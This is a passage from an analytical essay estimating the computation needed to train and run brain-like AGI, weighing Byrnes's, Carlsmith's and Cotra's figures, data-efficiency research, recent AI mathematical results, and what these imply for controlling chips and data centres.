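The table converts each estimate into RTX 4090s, assuming each card provides 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of ordinary arithmetic, 24 GB of memory and 10¹² bytes/s of bandwidth. At the card's 16-bit matrix rate, arithmetic would need half as many cards. A system needs enough cards to meet whichever requirement takes the most, and the table ignores time lost moving data between cards. The ten H100s that Byrnes expects researchers to use in practice have about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of 16-bit matrix arithmetic and 800 GB of memory. That is more than Carlsmith's best guess for arithmetic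 and Byrnes's revised figure for memory, but too little memory to store one byte per synapse.

| Estimate | Requirement | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1.2 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 12 |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1 to 1,200 |
| Sharma, central value | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 120 |
| Metaculus, by autumn 2025 | 9.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 1,200 |
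| Cannell, dense matrices | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,200 |
| Davidad, 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,200 |
| Metaculus, as Byrnes quoted it in 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3,600 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 to 75,000 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ FLOP/s | 12 million |
| **Memory bandwidth** | | |
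| Cannell | 10¹⁴ bytes/s | 100 |
| **Memory** | | |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | 1 |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 100 GB | 5 |
| Chip engineer | 68 TB | 2,800 |
| One byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses | 100 TB | 4,200 |
| Sharma | 10¹⁵ bytes | 42,000 |

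## Training a mind as against running one

An AGI that runs on a few graphics cards might still need a data centre for training. Byrnes estimates that training a human engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as running one for a year, while Holden Karnofsky puts the ratio for AI at several hundred million. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes was mostly inclined to dismiss the mismatch by saying that "different algorithms are different".

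The way LLMs learn explains much of why training one takes so much more computation than running it. Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing one, because the training program also has to work backwards through the network to adjust its parameters. An LLM writing at a human pace of ten tokens a second would produce about 3 × 10⁸ tokens in a year. GPT-3 learned from about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, so training it took about 3,000 times as much arithmetic as running it for a year at that pace. Meta's Llama 4 Scout learned from 4 × 10¹³ tokens, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Its ratio is therefore nearly 400,000, leaving out any later training by trial and error.

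A ratio of 300 million would require about 3 × 10¹⁶ tokens, which would take a hundred million years to read at a human pace. Karnofsky was extrapolating to models far larger than these, and LLMs need more text as they grow. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI can learn as much from twenty years of experience as a person does.

### The cost of twenty years

At Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a brain does about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP in twenty years (6.3 × 10⁸ seconds), or about 1/300 of the compute used to train GPT-4. The table repeats the calculation for Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and Cannell's 10¹⁷. It uses the RTX 4090's speed for ordinary arithmetic and the H100's speed for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, and assumes every chip runs at full speed throughout.

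| Brain's computing speed | FLOP in 20 years | Time on one RTX 4090 | RTX 4090s needed to finish in two weeks | Time on ten H100s | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²² | 24 years | 630 | 74 days | $42,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²³ | 240 years | 6,300 | 2 years | $420,000 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 years | 630,000 | 200 years | $42 million |

The costs come from a LessWrong commenter's 2025 estimate that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, "perhaps roughly human lifetime FLOP", cost about $200,000. The commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 in five years. At a steady rate of decline, it would be somewhat above $100,000 at the end of 2026. The actual cost depends on the rental price of H100s and how fully they are used. At full speed the job takes 84,000 H100-hours, so $200,000 corresponds to $2.40 an hour. If the chips sit idle half the time,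 the cost doubles.

A large company could manage even the bottom row, since Colossus 2 could do 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in half a day. A hobbyist or a small laboratory that wants results this year could manage only the top row.

### One gaming card or ten H100s

Byrnes makes three guesses about training in *Foom & Doom 1* that don't all describe the same machine: that one gaming GPU would be enough "even for training from scratch", that training would take a thousandth of the compute that LLMs used in 2022, and that it would last "maybe a couple weeks".

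According to a footnote, the thousandth is relative to GPT-4, so training would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, about a third of the figure in the table's top row. Ten H100s could finish in 23 days, so the claim of a couple of weeks fits the hardware he expects researchers to use. One RTX 4090 would take seven and a half years, or nearly four years at its faster 16-bit rate.

Byrnes concedes in another footnote that training on a single card might take "many months". For that to mean a year or less, the budget has to shrink by a further factor of four to eight. He could draw on the unjustified factor of 100 from his calculator argument. If the full factor applied, one card could finish in about three months and ten H100s in less than a day. His estimate for training an AGI on one card depends on this saving, though his estimate for running one does not.

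The schedule also depends on how much faster than a human the system can learn. Byrnes assumes a speed-up of at least 100 times, and at 100 times, twenty years of learning would take about ten weeks. Finishing in two weeks would require a speed-up of more than 500 times. He expects part of the speed-up to come from avoiding the time that humans waste. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he observes that the cleverest 15-year-olds are better programmers than most adults, even though they certainly haven't spent every minute of their lives learning efficiently.

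The rest has to come from running the mind faster or from running many copies and pooling what they learn. Transistors switch about ten million times faster than neurons, so speed within a chip is unlikely to be the obstacle, but sending signals between chips might be. On AI Impacts' measure of traffic, which assumes signals between arbitrary points, the best supercomputers of 2015 fell a little short of one brain at normal speed. Byrnes replies that most of the brain's connections are short. He calculates that if 400 chips each handled a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres wide, the traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of the total. He says he is not an expert on this, and his estimates of the wiring differ by more than a factor of ten.

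Running many copies would also ease Cannell's bandwidth problem, but the copies would need experience to learn from. Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual worlds to supply nearly all of that experience, with a little real-world practice at the end. If an AGI could only learn by handling real objects for tens of thousands of hours, faster chips wouldn't help.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did a similar calculation in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) would arrive. She makes separate forecasts from several quantities, most of them biological, which she calls anchors. Her lifetime anchor starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplies this by a factor centred on 1,000 because she expects computers to be less efficient than brains. She gives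 this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Her evolution anchor is far larger because it counts all the computation that nervous systems have done over the history of animal life.

The implications for governance depend almost entirely on whether training takes 10²⁴ FLOP or 1,000 times as much. Ten H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three years. They would need more than 3,000 years for 10²⁷ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could do in eight days.

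Cotra chose the factor partly because many existing models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Manufactured things also typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as natural ones, and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. She gave the anchor so little weight partly because, if a lifetime's worth of compute were enough for transformative AI, some rich company could already have built it. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP in 2019.

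Byrnes's best reply is that using the energy comparison to add a penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already translated neurons into operations on a chip. At the chip efficiency Byrnes assumed, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, already 10,000 times what a brain uses. Another factor of 1,000 would make that 200 megawatts, and nobody thinks simulating a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes that much. Byrnes expects the true factor to be well below one after a few years of optimisation, because of the calculator argument.

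Byrnes's reply about data is weaker. He says that an algorithm like the brain's would presumably need about as much data as a brain, which is true almost by definition but leaves open how closely the first working systems will resemble the brain. The critical commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects early versions to need about 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute to match top experts, and thinks that closing the gap will take a while. On Byrnes's own figures, that is 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the compute used to train GPT-4. Byrnes says no company had trained a brain-like AGI by 2019 because nobody has found the algorithm.

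The lifetime estimate also covers only training a human-level mind, while Byrnes predicts that tens of thousands of actors will be able to train ASI. The same commenter estimated, from how the Go program AlphaZero improved with compute, that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. That would raise the total from 6.3 × 10²² FLOP to between 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵, or 6 to 60 years on ten H100s. Go may be a poor guide, because John von Neumann grew up on the same twenty years of brain activity as anyone else, so a large difference in ability need not require a large difference in compute.

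### What evolution contributed

Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the newborn's brain. Evolution may therefore have done most of the training, and childhood may be only like the fine-tuning that developers give an LLM before release, which takes comparatively little compute. If so, an estimate of training compute based on a single lifetime leaves out most of the total.

The genome limits how much information evolution could have passed on. Its three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Byrnes's revised limit on what an adult has learned is more than a hundred times larger. The genome is also far too small to list the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, so it is more like source code for the brain, with the parameters set during each person's life.

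Byrnes adds that the cortex, which he believes learns nearly everything from scratch, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people have used this same design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection with survival on the savannah. Neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is, but the argument from the genome doesn't depend on the answer.

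Evolution's contribution may have been hard to find even though the genome is small, because finding a short program can take an enormous search. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives inborn drives as an example. Developers can probably rediscover a simple one such as curiosity, but others may be so finely tuned that recreating them takes a lot of computation. This would add more to the compute needed for research than to the compute needed for each training run. The first group to find the algorithm might use far more than a lifetime's worth of compute on experiments, while anyone who copied its code would need only enough for the run. In 2021, Byrnes thought there was a more than 25% chance that training from scratch would cost under $10 million, with one or two full-length runs and many smaller experiments.

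### Whether brains are undertrained

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, explains the human ratio of 20 differently. He thinks people die before their brains have had anything like the ideal amount of training.

The argument relies on a 2022 result known as Chinchilla, after the LLM that DeepMind built to test it. For a given amount of compute, LLMs do best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, the ideal is 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take six million years at ten a second. By the formula for LLMs, the ratio of training to running would then be about 19 million, much closer to Karnofsky's number than to Byrnes's. Humans could not evolve to live for six million years, so they evolved large brains that learn from far less data than the ideal.

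Even if Shulman is right that the brain is undertrained, it still becomes an engineer in twenty years. By Chinchilla's standard, brains split their compute badly between size and experience, and a smaller learner with more experience should match them using less compute. The problem for Byrnes is memory. If people learn quickly because their brains are so large, an AGI that learns as quickly may need all 10¹⁴ parameters, and about 4,200 gaming cards to hold them.

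Byrnes thinks this argument is partly right but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's memory capacity is much too small for the argument to work. People's skills also tend to level off with practice, which would be surprising if their brains had received only a tiny fraction of the ideal training, though he grants that ageing makes this evidence harder to interpret. Finally, he sees no reason why a law measured on LLMs should hold for the cortex.

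Size also seems unable to explain enough. A commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2* notes that, under Chinchilla, even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data, while the gap between people and LLMs is between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The formula that DeepMind fitted shows why:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term. In an infinitely large model the parameter term vanishes, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1.82 and leave the error the same as before. Since D has an exponent of only 0.28, the infinitely large model can reach that error with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data.

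In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen suggests a way around the formula. Brains may combine extreme size with unusually large and noisy learning steps. A network trained this way would memorise little and perform badly until late in training, when it would settle on a solution that generalises well. Gwern expects the method to save both data and compute, but it is still only a proposal. If it works, Chinchilla's curves would not apply to it, because DeepMind measured them on networks trained in the ordinary way.

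### Learning from little data

A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 12, while a frontier LLM trains on tens of trillions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most such comparisons are unfair, and that closing the remaining gap will usually take more compute.

The essay estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 15 times the information in a leading open model's training text. Byrnes replies in the comments that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are basically as clever as anyone else. He believes that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, though he hadn't checked the figure. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old has received less than a sixth of the information in the model's training text, so it is hard to attribute human intelligence to the amount of sensory data.

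People also bring earlier knowledge to each new task. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise things such as ladders. Players then took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. This earlier knowledge matters for claims that a teenager learns to drive in 30 hours, but less for the lifetime sum, which already includes the years people spend acquiring it.

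Several recent experiments have cut the amount of data that AI needs:

- **Text from related text.** Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents from similar ones in the same collection, then added its output to the training data. With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, this achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought.
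- **Patterns before language.** Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on moving grid patterns produced by simple random rules. After only 160 million tokens of these, it learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and beat a model that had started with ten times as much web text.
- **Practice in imagination.** Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to predict what happens in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised inside its own predictions. It was the first program to obtain diamonds, a long task, without ever playing the real game. Earlier systems did worse with 100 times as much data.

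An older program, EfficientZero V2 (2024), shows how uneven the results can be. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human score, but it beat people on only 15 of the games. On *Private Eye*, which rewards long exploration, it scored 100 against a human's 70,000 or so. Giving a model easier material first, as parents might, doesn't seem to help much. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, have tried this with little improvement.

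None of these programs learns as generally as a person does. Byrnes points out that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on books, videos and virtual worlds, and then learn to drive with 30 hours of practice. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That model would still only be able to drive, and it would need over a thousand times the memory of a Tesla's computer.

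Most of the methods that saved data used more computation. Only the grid patterns clearly saved both, and by well under a factor of two. Dreamer 4 needs few recordings because it does so much of its practice in imagined scenarios. Byrnes makes a similar point about AlphaZero's 40 million games against itself. If all but 100 of them had been imagined, he would still count 40 million. The lifetime sum for people likewise includes everything the brain does, daydreams as well as lessons.

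So these experiments are weak evidence that an AGI could be trained on a gaming card, and Byrnes relies mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does. The essay's author thinks that training an AGI will take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer GPU can provide, but that the finished system might run on one. In that case, governments would still have to deal with leaked copies.

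## Whether a far cheaper learning algorithm is waiting to be found

No existing program learns as much from as little experience as a person does, so Byrnes's low estimate for training depends on an algorithm nobody has written. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks LLMs lack it and that their developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

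### The case from the cortex

Byrnes's main evidence is that people readily learn to do things the brain did not evolve to do. Someone who has never operated a robot by remote control gets much better at it within a few hours, without any new research or genetic change. People with the same kind of brain can also go into industrial design or found a company. He concludes that people are versatile because they have a general method of learning rather than many specialised parts, and that an AGI with such a method would be just as versatile.

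Byrnes thinks nobody will have to adapt AGI to each new industry, because it will learn the job itself. This is more radical than most forecasts. Economists who regard AI as an ordinary technology expect engineers to do the adapting, and people who expect LLMs to become AGI think AIs will eventually do it.

He also thinks the method is fairly simple, because the cortex is uniform, the genome is small, and our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only a short time ago.

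These facts are strong evidence that the algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that people can easily find it. The genome's 750 megabytes are only an upper limit on the algorithm's length, and even a program a hundredth as long, which would fill seven or eight books, could take decades to work out. The comparison with chimpanzees is ambiguous, because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If size accounts for most of the difference in ability, the comparison supports the case for building bigger data centres.

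A uniform cortex would help researchers the most, since they could concentrate on one small piece of it. But Byrnes says there are dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's layers do. A correct and complete theory would run as a program that could see, talk and invent new sciences. Theorists have produced only toy models with no practical use.

### From the first signs to superintelligence

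Byrnes expects that once a brain-like system does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, turning it into ASI will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that the same transition takes in AI 2027, a scenario in which LLMs automate AI research. He guesses that the transition will take at most two calendar years, and he wouldn't rule out a single training run that passes both milestones within a week.

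Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to develop as AlphaZero did, starting from random moves. Most of the work was getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player, and going from there to far above any human took more training but little new research. An LLM that imitates people, by contrast, has no obvious way to go much beyond them. Anything that could stop brain-like AGI from becoming superhuman would probably have stopped it from doing serious intellectual work at all.

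The comparison with AlphaZero is weaker than it looks, because board games are unusually easy to learn from. The rules gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator, and every game ended with a clear result, but a scientist has neither. A brain-like system could become useful and then stall because it ran out of good experience to learn from, or because nobody could write a reward function for discoveries whose value takes years to establish.

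Byrnes also considers an objection, in the style of Paul Christiano, that the advantages that would carry an AGI past humans, such as more neurons, more speed and many copies, are all available before it reaches human level. Developers could use them early to make up for a weak algorithm, and progress would then look gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that lets a system do impressive work but keeps it below ASI through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could look up the missing details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

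He can't think of a bottleneck, but that is weak evidence that there isn't one, since LLMs seem to have had one. They were doing impressive work by 2022, yet he still doesn't count them as AGI after years of enormous investment. He attributes this to their reliance on imitation. In a note added in July 2026, he also argues that the long series of improvements to LLMs comes from their dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) makes that case at length.

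Byrnes's guess of 0 to 30 person-years also depends on when the count starts. He starts it when the new kind of AI does things that LLMs can't, because he expects it to attract little money or attention until then. LLMs have improved a great deal since he wrote that in June 2025, so the new AI would now have to be much more capable to reach that point. This makes his guess easier to believe, but only because more of the work would be done before the count starts. Governments would also get less warning.

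### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes partly accepts Christiano's objection that somebody would already have found a much better method. He agrees that such oversights are rare but gives a few examples: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. Suitcases and baseball bats never had thousands of highly paid researchers working on them, so they are weak evidence about AI. Causal inference is a better comparison, because capable people were working on it and the answer turned out to be fairly simple.

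AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, puts the chance at about 10% that a secret project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. The project would have at most a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. On LessWrong, a reader asked whether this estimate allowed for a rush to develop a brain-like design. The reply was that sudden improvements in architecture that work on far less compute than leading systems use have historically been rare. It added that people have long been free to think about brain-like designs and haven't succeeded, which suggests that the problem is hard. It also said that advances in neuroscience might make the problem easier, and that there would be more cause for worry if the deal somehow led to much more work on it.

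That last condition may hold in the scenario, where millions of AIs work at the level of top human experts. The plan is to monitor them closely, but some would presumably do neuroscience.

A formula due to Laplace gives a rough idea of what decades of failure imply. If *n* years of trying have brought no success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Counting from 1956, when researchers founded AI as a field, gives *n* = 70. The chance of success is then 7% in the next five years and 26% in the next twenty-five. But this treats every year as an equal attempt, even though far more people work on AI now than in 1956. If all past research amounts to, say, 15 years at today's rate, the chances rise to 24% and 61%. The record of failure is compatible with Byrnes's guess of 5 to 25 years, but the result depends heavily on how much research people are doing now compared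 with the past.

Big ideas in AI seem to be arriving faster. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists six landmarks on the way to modern LLMs: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024). Alexander argues that AGI could be close even if it requires a new paradigm, because that paradigm might be only one or two such steps from today's.

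Byrnes's argument, however, needs a rarer kind of idea, one that makes AI dramatically better on very little compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations from 2012 to 2023 at small scale. They could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain.

Another reason for doubt is that nobody has clearly beaten the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs. Its many rivals include state-space models such as Mamba, which keep a running summary of a text instead of comparing each word with all the earlier ones. The best rivals roughly match transformers, which suggests that all these designs are approaching a common limit. But developers train them all in much the same way, by having them predict text, so the limit may come from that kind of training. Byrnes also cites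 a 2020 comparison between transformers and an older design called the LSTM, which found that the two followed different curves of improvement as compute increased. If changing the design could shift the curve, he thinks a completely different learning algorithm could shift it much further.

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, has suggested that machine learning may already use the cortex's main tricks. On this view, the cortex is largely a big network that learns by predicting its inputs, as an LLM does. That would explain why decades of brain research have contributed so little to recent AI. It does not as easily explain why a child needs at most a thousandth as much text as an LLM. Making the LLM infinitely large would reduce the text it needs by only about a factor of ten. Either the cortex has another trick, or children get a great deal from their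 other experience and their inborn drives.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes's most prominent example of a problem that remained unsolved despite fame and money was the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Byrnes imagined a critic saying that companies would surely have proved the hypothesis by now if they had spent billions on it, as they have on AI. He answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily."

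Seventeen months later, the billions that companies had spent on AI led to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked it out with Claude, the company's LLM, and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

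Few people expected the proof so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. In August, Anthropic had described a failed attempt by an unreleased version of Claude, which still raised the proportion of zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at dinner the night before the news asked whether AI was still several years from a proof, and that he advised against being sure of such things any more.

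The proof supports one of Byrnes's points, that the best people in a field can fail for 167 years to find a solution that exists. But it also makes the years of failure less reassuring than either he or his critics assumed. Progress on the hypothesis looked slow until AI could help, and then the proof took months. If the same happened with learning algorithms, an estimate of 5 to 25 years could be too long.

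Byrnes had also suggested that a proof might be elegant in hindsight, as he thinks the core of intelligence will be. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't elegant yet. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it would run to about 60,000 pages if written out. Alpöge had said 250,000, then admitted that he was joking and that most of the material was probably unnecessary. He expects others to simplify it massively. Similarly, the first working version of a new learning algorithm might be bloated and need far more compute than the final one.

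### What LLMs can now do

Byrnes predicted in 2025 that LLMs would never become AGI, and that they would help to find the next paradigm only in the way that Google or a programming library does. The second claim no longer holds in mathematics, where Claude has suggested a kind of step that Google doesn't. Alpöge says he chose the direction. He had noticed two ideas that worked together in a simplified problem, and he found the setting in which they might apply to the real one. From then on, he says, Claude "far outpaced me". He singles out Claude's suggestion to apply one construction repeatedly, in a chain whose length grows with the square root of the size of the problem.

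Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, is more sceptical. The work took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, which Marcus thinks would have been unnecessary if AGI had arrived. Human guidance matters less in other recent work, however. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's method with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

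LLMs still fall short of Byrnes's own test, which was an AI that could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. A mathematical proof doesn't show that LLMs can do this, or that they can keep learning for years as a person does. He has since compared them to chess engines, which get stronger every year but will never take over the world. The comparison made more sense when LLMs were doing routine work. A system that can do original mathematics might help someone invent a better kind of AI, which a chess engine can't do.

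The methods behind the proof may carry over to AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks they should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Researchers can test a learning algorithm by training it and seeing how well it does. But training experiments are slow and noisy, while Lean checks a proof step almost instantly, and an algorithm that does well at small scale may not do well at large scale. Nor has anyone stated what the core of intelligence is as exactly as mathematicians had stated what they wanted to prove.

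### Faster ways to do old calculations

AI has also discovered new algorithms, which are closer to what Byrnes predicts than a proof is. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated methods for two basic calculations, multiplying whole numbers and computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Aaronson explained that month in *The Mathocalypse* that the standard methods take about *n* log *n* steps for an input of length *n*, and the new ones take very slightly fewer. The mathematician David Harvey wrote in a note that experts widely believed *n* log *n* was the best possible for multiplication.

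OpenAI did the same for matrix multiplication, the calculation that takes up most of an AI chip's time. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of research had brought this down to about *n*^2.37, and in October OpenAI published a method that needs about *n*^2.25. In November, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent. Many researchers had expected someone to reach *n*² eventually.

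Experts can be wrong about whether a faster method exists, even for calculations that thousands of people have studied since the 1960s. That helps Byrnes against anyone who thinks no better learning algorithm exists because nobody has found one. But the experts erred in both directions. They underestimated how fast whole numbers could be multiplied, and many overestimated how fast matrices could be.

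The savings are also small compared with the thousandfold reduction Byrnes expects. For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, going from *n*^2.37 to *n*^2.25 cuts the number of steps by a factor of three. In November OpenAI also found the lowest possible number of steps for the Fourier transform in the standard model, about *n* times the square root of log *n*. For a million data points, that is about 4.5 times fewer steps than *n* log *n*. Both figures ignore constant factors, which can be large enough to cancel the gain in practice.

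One difference between learning and these calculations supports Byrnes's view. The human brain is a working example of a machine that learns science in a few decades on 20 watts, whereas before October nobody had an example of a machine that multiplied whole numbers in fewer than *n* log *n* steps.

### Who would find it

Byrnes thinks the path to AGI is through researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. Some of the biggest advances in AI took very little hardware. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, set off the boom in deep learning with an image-recognition network they trained on two gaming graphics cards. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their largest model on eight GPUs in three and a half days. Google owned far more hardware, but the discovery didn't depend on it.

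The best-known companies trying to go beyond LLMs can now afford far more than a few GPUs. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which is trying to make AI generalise as well as people do, had raised $3 billion by April 2025. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of LLMs, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. A billion dollars would rent about 48,000 H100s for a year at $2.40 an hour each. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that writes software based on a theory of how columns of cortex work, is closer to what Byrnes has in mind. It started with a few million dollars from the Gates Foundation.

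A large laboratory would have an advantage in the search if its AI agents could propose and test new algorithms. The advantage is greatest if Byrnes is right about compute. By his estimate, ten H100s could complete a full training run in 23 days. Colossus 2 could complete 147,500 such runs in the same time. A small group could keep up only if toy experiments were enough to tell good ideas from bad ones, or if it had an insight the agents lacked.

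How much AI already speeds up AI research is disputed. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

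Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had told an interviewer that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

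These reports are about making LLMs better, which is where the large laboratories put most of their effort. A company can double the pace of that work without getting any closer to a brain-like algorithm. But if LLMs stopped improving, the same companies would have a strong reason to use their agents and data centres to look for another approach.

Byrnes doubts that LLMs will make the discovery, and says he isn't sure he would care if they did, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But how the discovery is made matters a great deal to anyone trying to control chips. If it takes thousands of agents running experiments in a giant data centre, limits on data centres would delay it, even though the finished algorithm could run almost anywhere. Those limits might not delay it at all if a few people with toy models can find the algorithm.

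A large laboratory that found such an algorithm could try to keep it secret, and governments could restrict what researchers publish. But other groups might soon find it independently. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had found a long-sought singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Quanta Magazine, this came 12 hours after an announcement by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge. Alpöge's own timeline for the Riemann proof starts with a result that OpenAI, his employer's main rival, announced on 6 October. He and Claude had their proof by 16 November.

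## How fast today's AI is getting cheaper to build and run

AGI could also reach small machines without any new kind of AI. LLM developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. If LLMs in giant data centres become AGI, people with much less hardware could have it later, and how much later depends on how quickly the computing power needed falls.

### Three costs that people confuse

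In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2, an early LLM. Seven years later, anyone could train an equally capable model for $73 by running nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, on eight H100s for three hours. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from cheaper chips (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), better training data (8), and software that makes fuller use of the chips (2.5).

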